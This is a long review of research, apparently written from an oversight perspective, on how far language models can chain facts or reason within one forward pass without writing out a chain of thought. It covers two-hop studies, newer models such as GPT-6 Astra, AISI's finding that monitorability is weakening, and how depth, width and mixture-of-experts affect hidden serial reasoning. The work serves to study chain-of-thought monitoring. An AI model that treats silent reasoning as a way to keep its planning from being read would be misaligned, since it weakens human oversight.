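Few experiments since 2024 meet all of these conditions, so a higher score for a newer model doesn't prove that it reasons better without writing. Many of the experiments test the simplest kind of multi-step reasoning, using questions that chain two facts, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" The first step, or hop, goes from the song to John Lennon, and the second goes from Lennon to Yoko Ono. A model that can't write down Lennon's name has to do both hops before it produces its first token.

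In 2024 it still looked possible that models couldn't do even this, in which case a plan with dozens of steps would almost certainly have to be written out.

### Larger models got better at half of the task

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for the two hops inside the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. They examined the model's internal state as it processed 45,595 prompts of 52 types, rather than scoring its answers.

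If the model does the first hop in the question about "Imagine", its internal state at the end of the phrase "the performer of Imagine" should point towards the name John. The test is whether swapping in another song, such as "Thriller", makes the state point less towards that name. If the model weren't doing the first hop, this would happen about half the time. It happened in up to 71% of cases in the smallest model, depending on the layer, and more often in the larger models.

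To test the second hop, such as from John Lennon to Yoko Ono, Yang and colleagues pushed LLaMA-2's internal state further towards the intermediate person, Lennon. They then checked whether the model's prediction moved closer to the one it makes for the direct prompt "The spouse of John Lennon is". It did in about 60% of cases, again compared with 50% by chance. This rate stayed roughly the same from the smallest model to the largest, although larger models were better at the first hop, identifying Lennon.

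Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. That is weak evidence of a connected chain, because two unrelated effects with rates of 70% and 60% would coincide in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of cases. The rate also varied widely between types of question. For up to 23% of the types, both effects appeared in more than 80% of prompts, so the models seemed able to do two-hop reasoning for some combinations of facts and not for others.

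### Taking away the shortcuts

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without making both hops. Many web pages mention both "Imagine" and Yoko Ono, so a model could link the song to her without going through Lennon. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) built a test that excludes such links and gave it to 41 models.

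They took pairs of connected facts from the database Wikidata and threw out every question whose starting point and answer appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. The "Imagine" question would not have survived this filter. The 7,232 questions that did are stranger, for example who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born. For each model, Yang and colleagues then dropped the questions that it could answer with the starting point blanked out, since it was probably guessing, and those where it wrote down the middle step. The score counts only questions for which the model knows both facts separately:

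$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{both facts known and combined question right}}{\text{both facts known}}$$

The best results without written reasoning were 8.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 7.6% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o got 92.8% when it could write out its reasoning. On a similar set of questions without these precautions, the models scored about three times as high. Much of what had looked like silent reasoning in earlier tests was therefore probably something else.

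But the 8% figure mostly reflects questions where the fact in the middle is a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6.7% on these and GPT-4o scored 5.7%. When the middle fact was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, they scored 82.6% and 84.5%. The filter had removed nearly all the other questions, so 6,975 of the 7,232 in the test go through a year, and the type about birth years and the literature prize alone makes up 62% of the test. The high scores for countries come from at most 166 questions. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better on countries because training text more often presents facts about them together or already combined.

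Larger models did slightly better without written reasoning. On questions whose separate facts both models knew, GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4. The advantage of larger models was much greater with written reasoning.

The clearest evidence that some of the successes were real comes from OLMo 7B, an open model whose developers published its training text in order. This let Yang and colleagues confirm that no passage it had trained on contained both the starting point and the answer. There were 110 questions for which the model could recall both facts at some point in training. It answered 13 of these correctly at some point, and for 12 of the 13 it had learned the separate facts first.

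### Facts that exist nowhere else

Another way to rule out shortcuts is to invent the facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) did this in *The Two-Hop Curse* to find out whether the difficulty is fundamental. If it is, models would probably also have to write down the far longer reasoning behind serious harms. Their first results suggested that the difficulty might be fundamental. They then added experiments and gave the paper a milder title, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*.

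Researchers made up 693 triplets, each consisting of a person, their spouse and the city where the spouse was born. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models on these facts: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, and the two facts of a triplet never appeared in the same document. For 450 of the triplets, the training data also included the combined question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both directly and with the reasoning written out, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. The test used the combined questions for the other 243 triplets.

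All four models recalled the separate facts perfectly, and they did well on the combined questions when they could write "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in" before naming the city. Without writing, they did no better than chance. The two open models showed no sign of even partial success, giving the right city about the same probability as a city taken at random from the other answers.

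One possible cause is the order of the layers. The second fact may be stored in layers that have already run by the time the model finds the first, as in the experiments of Kohli and colleagues. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, so accuracy should have been near 50% instead of near zero.

Balesni and colleagues also tested this directly by training the first facts into roughly the first 12 layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into the next 12, freezing the rest of the network each time. They then trained all the layers on combined questions, but the model still performed at chance. They also tried rewarding the model when its internal state at layer 10 pointed to the person who links the two facts. It learned this for the people in its training questions, but not for new ones.

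Doing the second lookup in a later layer than the first may not help, because the model learns about Lennon differently in each case. When it learns who performed "Imagine", it learns to produce an internal state that leads it to output the words "John Lennon". When it learns whom Lennon married, it learns to respond to those words as input. Nothing in this training makes the two internal states alike, so the second lookup may fail because it receives the name in a form it wasn't trained on. Writing the name out avoids this problem because the model then reads it as input. Balesni and colleagues offer this explanation only as a hypothesis, but later experiments support it.

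The models did better in three easier settings:

- When both facts of a triplet appeared in the same training document, Llama 3 8B answered some combined questions correctly without writing. It may have learned a direct link from Russ to Showing, as it may have from "Imagine" to Ono.
- It also answered some correctly when the prompt contained both facts among those of ten other triplets. It then had to combine the facts but didn't have to recall them.
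- When only the first fact was invented and the second was one the model knew from its original training, it got about 20% right. For example, it learned that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and had to say who created that language.

The third result is the most important, because no shortcut can link a fictional person to a real programmer. The 20% figure understates how often the model combined facts it knew. It knew only about 65% of the real facts when asked directly, so it succeeded in roughly a third of the cases where it could have. Balesni and colleagues found this surprising and couldn't explain why one familiar fact makes such a difference.

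Changing how the model learned one of the facts was enough to undermine the conclusion that silent reasoning barely exists and that written reasoning is therefore safe to rely on. A developer could have cited the first experiment alone as evidence for that conclusion.

### Why knowing both facts isn't enough

Two 2026 papers examined the failure in small networks trained from scratch. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on facts about abstract symbols. All the facts appeared on their own, and some also appeared in two-hop examples. The network learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in such examples, even when the first had not. If the second fact had only appeared alone, the network always failed.

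Zhang and colleagues traced this to how the network divides work between its layers. By layer 5, it had identified the intermediate entity, so the first hop worked. The second hop required the upper layers to look up that entity's spouse, which they had never learned to do. When the network learns a single fact, such as whom Lennon married, the lower layers complete the whole lookup, and the upper layers only have to turn the result into an output. For single facts, the state at the top was an almost exactly linear function of the state at layer 5, as one would expect if the upper layers did little more than pass the answer on.

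This would also explain why Balesni and colleagues failed even though they correctly placed the second facts in higher layers than the first. Their network learned the second facts from ordinary sentences containing the spouse's name, not from the internal state that the first hop produces. When Zhang and colleagues gave the upper layers extra training on single facts presented as internal states, their network answered many of the questions it had previously failed. Sharing weights between the lower and upper four layers also worked, for the same reason that looping helped in Kohli and colleagues' experiments.

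A standard transformer can learn to do the second hop through a change in its training data alone. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) added a second copy of every fact to the training data of an eight-layer transformer. In each copy, a meaningless placeholder shifted the fact's relation to the position of the second relation in a two-hop question. The network then answered two-hop questions made entirely of facts it had never had to combine. With the original data, its accuracy on these questions had stayed near zero.

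This worked only when the extra copies included both facts used in two-hop examples and facts that weren't, so that one format connected the two groups. When only some of the uncombined facts had extra copies, the improvement was partial. Without any two-hop examples, the network did not learn to combine facts at all. Rewording the facts is apparently not enough, since Balesni and colleagues had used 30 wordings of each.

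Venuto and Venuto's network had only 200 symbols to handle, and nobody arranges web text this way. But their result means the failures of 2024 came at least partly from how training presents facts to models. A developer could improve silent reasoning by changing the data, perhaps without intending to, and the description of the architecture would not show the improvement.

### One test for eighteen models

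Two-hop questions test recall as much as reasoning. Hagendorff and Fabi (2025), in *Beyond Chains of Thought*, used a broader test, in which the language of a model's reply indicates its answer. In a typical item, the model must respond to an unrelated task in Italian if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5 and in English if it is smaller. The first token of the reply commits the model to a language, so it has to solve the problem before it writes anything. The 4,000 items cover eight kinds of reasoning, including arithmetic, cause and effect, positions in space and what other people believe.

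GPT-4.5 did best of the 18 models, with 74.7%, followed by Grok-2 with 67.2% and the largest Llama 3.1 model with 65.6%. Small models mostly came last. Newer versions were not always better:

| Older model | Score (%) | Newer model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.4 | Llama 3.3 70B | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.4 | Llama 4 Maverick | 64.9 |

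With 4,000 items, the first two differences are too large to be chance, but the third could be. Hagendorff and Fabi suggest that Llama 4 did poorly because it uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. This can't explain the drop from Llama 3.1 to 3.3, because both models have 70 billion parameters and use all of them for each token.

The drops may have little to do with reasoning. English was the wrong choice in every item, and models tend to reply in the language of the prompt. Random guessing would score 50%, but GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 21.7% and Llama 4 Scout 11.5%, presumably because they often replied in English whatever the answer was. A newer model could therefore score lower just because its developers had trained it to stay in the user's language.

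Hagendorff and Fabi ran a control with 800 items in which English was the correct response language, and the models averaged 86.5%. They take this as a sign that the models were solving the problems and not merely switching languages whenever they saw this kind of instruction. The result does count against automatic switching, but a tendency to reply in English would explain it equally well, since a model that always did so would score 100% on the control and 0% on the main test. Averaging each model's scores on the two conditions would be a fairer measure, because a model that chose its language by coin flip and one that always replied in English would both score 50%.

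GPT-4.5 may have had another advantage, because Hagendorff and Fabi used it to generate the items from templates they had written by hand. On a separate set of additions that grew steadily harder, it averaged 95.4% with only a small decline, while the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model fell steeply. English was always the wrong choice in this set too. GPT-4o mini averaged 85.8% with hardly more decline than GPT-4.5, and Hagendorff and Fabi suspect that it relied on a shortcut.

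Up to the spring of 2025, larger models usually did better than smaller ones, but a newer version of a model often did no better than an older version of similar size.

### The jump in 2026

In September 2026, Subramani published an informal comparison of GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. He wrote 24 prompts, most of them questions that chain several facts, and told both models to answer in their first token. According to OpenAI's software, neither used any reasoning tokens. Each model answered each prompt at least 20 times, and Astra did as well as or better than Sol on all 24.

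In one group of four questions, the models had to find the inventor a capital city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. The easiest version gives the city, and each of the others adds one hop at the beginning. All four have the same answer.

| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) |
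|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, but on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20 | 0 |

Even the easiest version requires the model to find the inventor, count the letters and recall the element. Subramani puts Astra's limit at about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. Most surnames have between four and nine letters, so a model that guessed among the elements matching those lengths might be right one time in six. Sol's 30% and Astra's 20% are therefore little evidence that the models completed the steps, but 62% and 70% are far too high to be explained by guessing.

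Subramani made up the questions himself, so they are unlikely to have been in either model's training data. Unlike Yang and colleagues, he didn't filter out shortcuts, and a model that strongly associates Ulm with the Danube may not need a full hop to get from one to the other. But Astra's accuracy fell with every added hop, which suggests that each one required some computation. The main weakness is the small number of questions. Asking the same question 50 times shows how reliably a model answers it, not how well it would answer others, and Subramani says the study was not very systematic.

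AISI, which tests models before their release, reported in December 2026 that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. One of these properties is that models need to write out hard reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that AISI gave models mathematics problems and rated each by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved much harder problems than any model AISI had tested before.

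*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) provides a third piece of evidence, citing a demonstration by Nanda that Astra can solve complex reasoning tasks without a chain of thought. Together with OpenAI's statement about Astra, this leaves little doubt that the improvement is real.

### Is it the architecture or the training?

Subramani's explanation is that Astra loops its layers, as the unconfirmed news report said, and so gets several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. In small experiments, looping has helped most on two-hop questions, so a looped model should show a large gain on them.

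OpenAI disputes that the design is responsible. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says in a statement quoted by Raschka that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also says that chain-of-thought monitoring is getting harder for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture. The depth figure doesn't rule out looping, since running a stack of layers twice would at most double its depth. It also doesn't show that looping had little effect, since a looped network beat an ordinary one of the same depth in experiments by Kohli and colleagues.

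The alternative explanation is better training. Raschka thinks Astra's strong overall performance comes more from improved training methods and data than from looping. According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes the gain in silent reasoning to the model being more intelligent, but he objects that this doesn't explain how it fits more steps into one pass. Venuto and Venuto's work suggests one way it could, since a network trained on facts in the right forms learns to use them at the second hop without extra layers.

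Both explanations may be right, and no published experiment on Astra separates their effects. If training accounts for most of the gain, silent reasoning could keep improving even if developers promised to avoid looped models and kept that promise.

### Which comparisons are like for like

The 8% from 2024 and Astra's 70% come from different questions, and only the 8% was measured with shortcuts excluded, so the two figures don't show that silent reasoning improved ninefold in two years. It would be just as misleading to conclude that GPT-4o is better than Astra because it scored 84.5% on questions about countries.

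The comparisons by size, from LLaMA-2 7B to 70B and from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o, use the same questions for every model. Each stays within one generation, so they show the effect of more parameters but not of newer training. Hagendorff and Fabi tested successive model versions on identical items, and the two Llama models they compared have the same number of parameters. Their comparison is therefore the closest match between generations, although their test also measures how readily a model switches from English to another language.

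Subramani's comparison used the same prompts and settings for both models, and the gap it found is large enough that some carelessness in the method would not erase it. But it covers only two models from one company, which may differ in architecture as well as training. AISI's results are stronger evidence of a trend because AISI rated its problems on one scale for older and newer models. However, the problems are competition mathematics, which developers train their models on heavily, so the results may overstate progress on other kinds of thinking.

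The evidence suggests that newer models do solve more without writing, and that most of the documented gain came in 2026. It is much less certain how steady the trend is, because so much of the evidence for the jump concerns Astra. A similar gain in another company's model with a known, ordinary architecture would resolve much of this uncertainty. Testing current models on Yang and colleagues' filtered questions would also help, but those questions have been public since 2024, so a fair test would need new ones built in the same way.

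Silent reasoning remains far weaker than written reasoning. Subramani thinks the chained questions that Astra gets wrong would take people less than two minutes if they knew the relevant facts. But the earlier failure at two hops, which had suggested a low and perhaps permanent limit on silent reasoning, is no longer evidence that a model must write down anything more complicated than a single lookup.

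## What depth, width and mixture-of-experts add

People usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers can add parameters by stacking more layers, by lengthening the list of numbers that each layer works on (the model's width), or by putting many parallel sub-networks in a layer and using only a few of them for each token (mixture-of-experts). Only extra layers give a forward pass more serial steps. A wider layer can do more at once, and extra sub-networks mostly give the model more room for facts. So a larger model can't necessarily reason for longer without writing, and an overseer needs to know whether the added parameters went into depth, width or sub-networks.

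In an ordinary transformer with $\ell$ layers and width $m$, the layers hold roughly $12\,\ell m^2$ parameters. Doubling the depth doubles that number and doubling the width quadruples it, so a developer could use four times as many parameters to make a model four times as deep or twice as wide.

### Longer mental chains need more layers

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, compared deep and wide networks on grade-school word problems, for example about how many backpacks each classroom in a school holds. They generated the problems with a program so that they could control them completely. Each sentence defines one quantity in terms of others, the sentences come in random order, and some quantities are irrelevant to the question. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so large numbers don't cause mistakes. The researchers trained small networks from scratch to write out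 solutions and tested them on problems whose structure had not appeared in training.

A network with 16 layers and a width of 576 solved longer problems than one with 4 layers and a width of 1,920, although the shallower network was twice as large. The networks wrote out their working, and each written step took only a small calculation. The harder part was deciding what to calculate, and in what order, before writing the first step. Suppose the question asks for A, which depends on B, which depends on C, while D is irrelevant. The shortest solution starts with C, so the network has to trace back from A to B to C before it writes anything. The networks almost always wrote the shortest solution. When Ye and colleagues examined the internal states, they could tell which quantities the solution would need before the network had started writing it.

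A monitor that read these solutions would see every calculation, but not how the network selected which ones to do. That is a problem for step supervision, since this selection may be what a monitor most needs to see. But the networks were trained only on these problems, which took at most a few dozen operations, and Ye and colleagues don't claim that the result carries over directly to models like GPT-4.

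### Do large models use their extra layers?

A model trained on web text may have many layers without using them to chain steps together. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They gave it grade-school mathematics problems, skipped one layer at a time, and measured how much the output of the later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed much of the later layers' output. Skipping one in the second half changed the model's prediction for the current token but had little effect on the other late layers and almost none on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. They concluded that the second half mostly adjusts next-token probabilities and doesn't produce results for other layers to build on.

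If the model did chain its steps through the layers, harder problems should draw more on the later ones. To test this, Csordás and colleagues computed a depth score, which is the average layer number weighted by importance:

$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{\ell} i\,\frac{e_i}{\sum_j e_j}$$

Here $e_i$ is the effect that skipping layer $i$ has on later tokens. The score didn't rise with the number of hops in a question or the difficulty of competition mathematics problems.

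Larger models didn't seem to use their extra layers for new kinds of work either. Csordás and colleagues tried to predict the internal states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. A layer a third of the way up the small model best predicted a layer about a third of the way up the large one, as if the large model were doing the same work in smaller steps.

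These results are better evidence of how these models normally work than of what their depth would allow. The depth scores come from 20 examples per difficulty level. Models of that generation also usually failed two-hop questions unless they could write out their reasoning, and a model that never makes the second hop won't use extra layers for it. The score also excludes anything a late layer does only for the current token, which might include the last hop of a single-pass answer.

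Training explains at least part of the result. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, later steps of a calculation did use later layers, which fits what Ye and colleagues had found. The effect was stronger in models trained to predict only the answers, rather than the questions as well. On one set of calculations longer than those in training, training on answers alone raised the accuracy of an ordinary transformer from 41% to 48%, and that of a looped model from 36% to 63%. Fine-tuning an already trained Llama model mostly didn't change how it used its layers. So transformers can learn to use their depth for chains of steps, but training on general text doesn't seem to teach them to do this much. If so, today's models don't make full use of their depth, and better training could get more silent reasoning out of the same number of layers.

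### Measuring effective depth

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied similar methods to Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes to measure their effective depth, the layer at which the useful work stops. They defined it in three ways. The first is the layer at which the model, on average, stops cancelling features in its internal state and starts strengthening them. The second is the layer at which the distance between the provisional prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum. The third is the layer at which the five most likely tokens first overlap with the final five by more than 30%. The table shows the results on grade-school mathematics for the versions trained to follow instructions.

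| Parameters (billions) | Layers | Features strengthen | Distance halved | Top tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 28 | 20 | 22 | 23 |
| 7 | 28 | 20 | 25 | 26 |
| 14 | 48 | 32 | 41 | 45 |
| 32 | 64 | 46 | 58 | 60 |

By the first measure, the share of layers that do distinct work stays at around 70% to 75% as models get larger, which Hu and colleagues see as a sign that larger models waste more layers. But for silent reasoning, the share matters less than the number of such layers, which more than doubles from the smallest model to the largest. The three measures also give different estimates of how many of the largest model's 64 layers are idle, from 4 to 18. Hu and colleagues admit that their measures are somewhat unstable, and the second gave an effective depth of 1 for one small model.

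Hu and colleagues also compared these models with versions that DeepSeek had trained to write long chains of thought. They found that the training did not increase the effective depth, which in the largest model was 46 layers before and 42 after. Harder tasks didn't increase it either. In these models, at least, better reasoning seems to have come from more writing, which overseers can read, rather than from more work inside each pass.

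If most layers don't build on each other, it is puzzling that deeper models do better. Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted the scores of 132 models on a public leaderboard even after they allowed for other aspects of scale. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, explain this by averaging. They fitted the prediction error $L$ of about 200 models from an earlier study of scaling with

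$$L = \frac{a}{m^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{\ell^{\beta}} + \frac{c}{T^{\gamma}} + L_0$$

where $T$ is the amount of training text and $L_0$ is the error that no model can avoid. The exponent for depth, $\beta$, came out at 1.2, give or take 0.3. Doubling the number of layers therefore roughly halves the part of the error that comes from limited depth.

Averaging would produce about this exponent. If many layers make similar estimates with independent errors, the error of their average shrinks as $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, as it does with repeated measurements. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of that error, so it shrinks as $1/\ell$. Liu and colleagues tested this idea by training small networks to imitate a much deeper one. When the deeper network's layers were unrelated, the exponent was close to 1, and the small networks' internal states changed from layer to layer much as those of real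 language models do. When all its layers were the same, so that the state changed smoothly, the exponent rose to about 3 once the small networks had trained long enough.

Averaging doesn't rule out serial reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that layers may form groups with different functions. In one model, an early group gathers information about the Space Needle, and a later group uses it to produce "Seattle". On this view, extra layers make the groups bigger, which makes each step more reliable without adding steps. More reliable steps would still help a model reason silently. A five-step chain succeeds about 33% of the time if each step has an 80% chance of being right, and about 77% of the time if each has a 95% chance.

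In September 2026, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, showed how easily such measures can mislead. They compare a model's internal states at every pair of layers and summarise the similarities in one number:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\ell}{1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\ell-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{\ell}\right)\rho(k)}$$

where $\rho(k)$ is the average similarity of states $k$ layers apart. If the states had nothing in common, $D_{\text{eff}}$ would equal the number of layers, and if they were all the same, it would be 1. Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers, scores about 1.3.

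Gahtan and colleagues explain that neighbouring states would look alike even if every layer contributed something entirely new, so a low score doesn't mean the model wastes nearly all of its depth. Each layer adds its result to a running total, so the state after 41 layers is the state after 40 plus one more contribution. If every contribution were entirely new, the measure would equal $2\ell/(\ell+1)$, which is always below 2. Real models mostly score 20% to 44% lower than that, because their layers' contributions resemble each other. But an untrained copy of Qwen3.5-27B with random weights scores almost the same as the trained model.

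This weakens any argument that layers are idle because they change the state only a little. It doesn't affect the experiments in which Csordás and colleagues skipped layers, because those measured what depends on a layer rather than how similar the states look. Those experiments are still the best evidence that large models trained in 2024 and 2025 did little with the second half of their layers except refine their prediction of the next token. No one has published a similar experiment on the models that improved so much at silent reasoning in 2026.

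### Why width can't replace depth on serial problems

Extra width can't make up for missing layers on problems like tracking the five cups. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with the input length, as long as a computer with very little memory could compute the weights for each length. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, as theorists believe, such a transformer could track the cups through lists of every length only if its width grew faster than any polynomial.

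They found the same pattern in a second series of their training experiments on the cups task, in which they kept the number of layers at six and varied the width from 128 to 1,024. The longest list of instructions $n$ that the networks could reliably follow fits

$$n \approx 7.2\log_2 m - 41.7$$

Doubling the width therefore adds about seven instructions, however long the list already is, while adding 4.8 layers doubles the list's length. By this formula, a six-layer network would need a width of around 500 trillion to match one with 24 layers and a width of 512. Extrapolating this far from a line fitted to four widths is unreliable, but even if the estimate were a billion times too high, the six-layer network would still need an impractical width of around 500,000.

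Merrill and Sabharwal note that width may matter more than depth for tasks that need a lot of knowledge or that split into parts the network can handle in parallel.

### The argument for wider models

*The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) argues that developers have made their models too deep. Fahim and Karim trained 30 models of different depths and widths and report that, beyond a certain depth, adding layers makes predictions worse. At about 7 billion parameters, a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 had an average error of 2.298, and one with 64 layers and a width of 2,816 had an average error of 2.417. They attribute this to the training signal fading as it travels back from the top layer, so that the lowest layers of a deep model learn too little. They recommend increasing width much faster than depth, and suggest that GPT-3, which has 96 layers, would have been better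 with 24.

The evidence for this is thin. Fahim and Karim trained each shape only once and used the same learning rate for all of them, although deep and shallow networks may need different rates. They tried only two shapes at the largest size, and the deeper one was about 7% smaller according to their main results (another passage gives it slightly more parameters). By their formula, the limit for their best model with 3 billion parameters is about 19 layers, yet that model has 40. Their derivation of how fast width should grow also has a gap. It starts from an error that depends only on the total number of parameters and the amount of data, so it can't be used to determine which shape is better.

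The formula that Liu and colleagues fitted to many more models implies instead that developers should increase width and depth in proportion, because its exponents for the two are both close to 1.

Even if very deep models predict text less well, that wouldn't contradict the theorem about width. Prediction error is an average over every token in ordinary text, and few tokens need a long chain of silent steps. If one token in a thousand does, and a shallower model's error on those tokens is higher by 2, its average error rises by only 0.002, far less than the 0.12 gap between the two models with about 7 billion parameters. A wide model can therefore have a lower average error and still be much worse at the few tokens where depth matters.

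If the line that Merrill and Sabharwal fitted for depth held that far, redesigning GPT-3 with 24 layers instead of 96 would shorten the longest list it could follow by a factor of more than 30,000. GPT-3 almost certainly doesn't use its layers that well, so the real loss would be much smaller. But a developer who looked only at average error wouldn't notice it. A move towards wider, shallower models would help oversight, because they would have to do more of their serial work in text.

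### How mixture-of-experts models work

Most of the recent growth in parameters has come from mixture-of-experts models. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token uses every parameter. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feedforward step in a layer with many separate feedforward networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Leading models that use this design include Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025, *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*).

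The router gives each expert $i$ a score $s_i$ based on the token's current list of numbers $x$. It keeps the set $S$ of the highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs, with more weight on those that scored higher:

$$y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\,\mathrm{FFN}_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}}$$

If the top two experts score 2 and 1, their weights are about 0.73 and 0.27, and the other experts are not run for that token. If there are 64 experts and each token uses two, the feedforward steps use only 1/32 of their parameters on any token. The parameters a token uses are called active parameters, and they largely determine how much computation the token takes.

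The chosen experts in a layer work side by side, so a layer with 256 experts is no deeper than one with eight.

### Experts help memory more than reasoning

A mixture-of-experts model also has to be narrower than a dense model with the same total number of parameters. Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, work out by how much. The parameters in a dense layer grow with the square of its width, $m^2$, and $K$ experts multiply that number by $K$. To keep the total the same, the width has to shrink to

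$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{K}}$$

A dense model with a width of 4,096 therefore corresponds to a model with 64 experts and a width of only 512.

Jelassi and colleagues prove that splitting a layer into experts can leave it unable to solve a whole kind of problem. Their example is deciding whether a path of exactly two steps connects two points in a graph. In a one-layer network, attention first compresses the list of connections into a few lists of numbers whose length depends on the width, and the experts receive only those. If these lists are too short to hold the information needed, no expert can recover it. A dense layer as wide as the number of points can always answer, but a mixture-of-experts layer with the same total number of parameters can't once it has more than roughly $(\log N)^2$ experts for an input of length $N$. The proof covers only a single layer, and a real model with dozens of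 layers could gather the information in stages.

Experts are very efficient for memorising. To memorise $n$ arbitrary examples, a dense model needs a number of parameters roughly proportional to $n$, and it uses them all on every token. A mixture-of-experts model needs about as many in total, but only roughly $\sqrt{nm}$ of them need to be active, because the router sends each example to the expert that has stored it.

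To see whether trained models behave this way, Jelassi and colleagues gave 12-layer networks two artificial tasks. In the first, the network learned a phone book of random names and eight-digit numbers. The largest book it could recall with at least 90% accuracy depended on its total number of parameters, active or not. A mixture-of-experts network with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense network with ten times as many. In the second task, the network had to find the shortest path in a new graph of 50 points. Extra experts helped little here, and accuracy depended mainly on the number of active parameters. The network wrote the path one point at a time, so the task tested written reasoning as well as what fits into one pass.

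They then trained 20-layer models on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics. Mixture-of-experts models matched dense models with the same total number of parameters on questions about world knowledge, but did worse on common sense and mathematics. Larger mixture-of-experts models also had a wider gap in performance between problems they had seen in training and new ones, which suggests that they had memorised more of the training problems.

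These comparisons hold the total number of parameters constant, so the mixture-of-experts models did much less computation per token. The results therefore don't show that experts make a model worse at reasoning. Adding experts to a model of a given width and depth gives it a lot more knowledge and perhaps slightly better reasoning.

### How many experts are too many

Nakamura and colleagues found that adding experts can eventually hurt reasoning. They trained families of 16-layer models on 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 of them active. Adding experts always reduced the error on the training text and steadily raised scores on trivia questions, but scores on grade-school mathematics rose at first and then fell. Models trained on code showed a similar pattern.

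Reasoning seems to depend on both computation per token and training data per parameter. Among models with the same training error, those that used more experts at a time did better at mathematics. Each expert trains on only some of the tokens, on average a quarter when two of eight experts are active and less than 1% when two of 256 are. Mathematics scores peaked at around 20 training tokens per parameter, counting all the experts, while trivia scores kept improving as this ratio fell.

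Further training with reinforcement learning raised the mathematics scores but didn't remove the decline in models with too many experts. Taking each model's most common answer from 128 attempts at each problem didn't remove it either.

At 20 tokens per parameter, 125 billion tokens is enough for only about 6 billion total parameters. Nakamura and colleagues point out that developers with more data could train models with a larger share of inactive experts before reasoning suffers. If the same ratio held at a larger scale, 20 trillion tokens would be enough for a model with a trillion parameters. The decline in reasoning is therefore a problem of too little data, and it may not affect the best-funded developers.

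The line between memory and reasoning is also less clear than these studies suggest. In the HellaSwag test, a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. Nakamura and colleagues count this as memory, while Jelassi and colleagues count it as common-sense reasoning. Memory can also replace reasoning in silent planning, so adding experts may let a model do more in one pass without giving it more steps.

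### Are mixture-of-experts models worse in a single pass?

If reasoning depends on active parameters, mixture-of-experts models should do worse than dense models of the same total size when they can't write out their reasoning. Hagendorff and Fabi suggested that this explains Llama 4's poor results. But their evidence can't establish it, because their test also measures how readily a model switches languages, and the Llama generations they compared had different training data.

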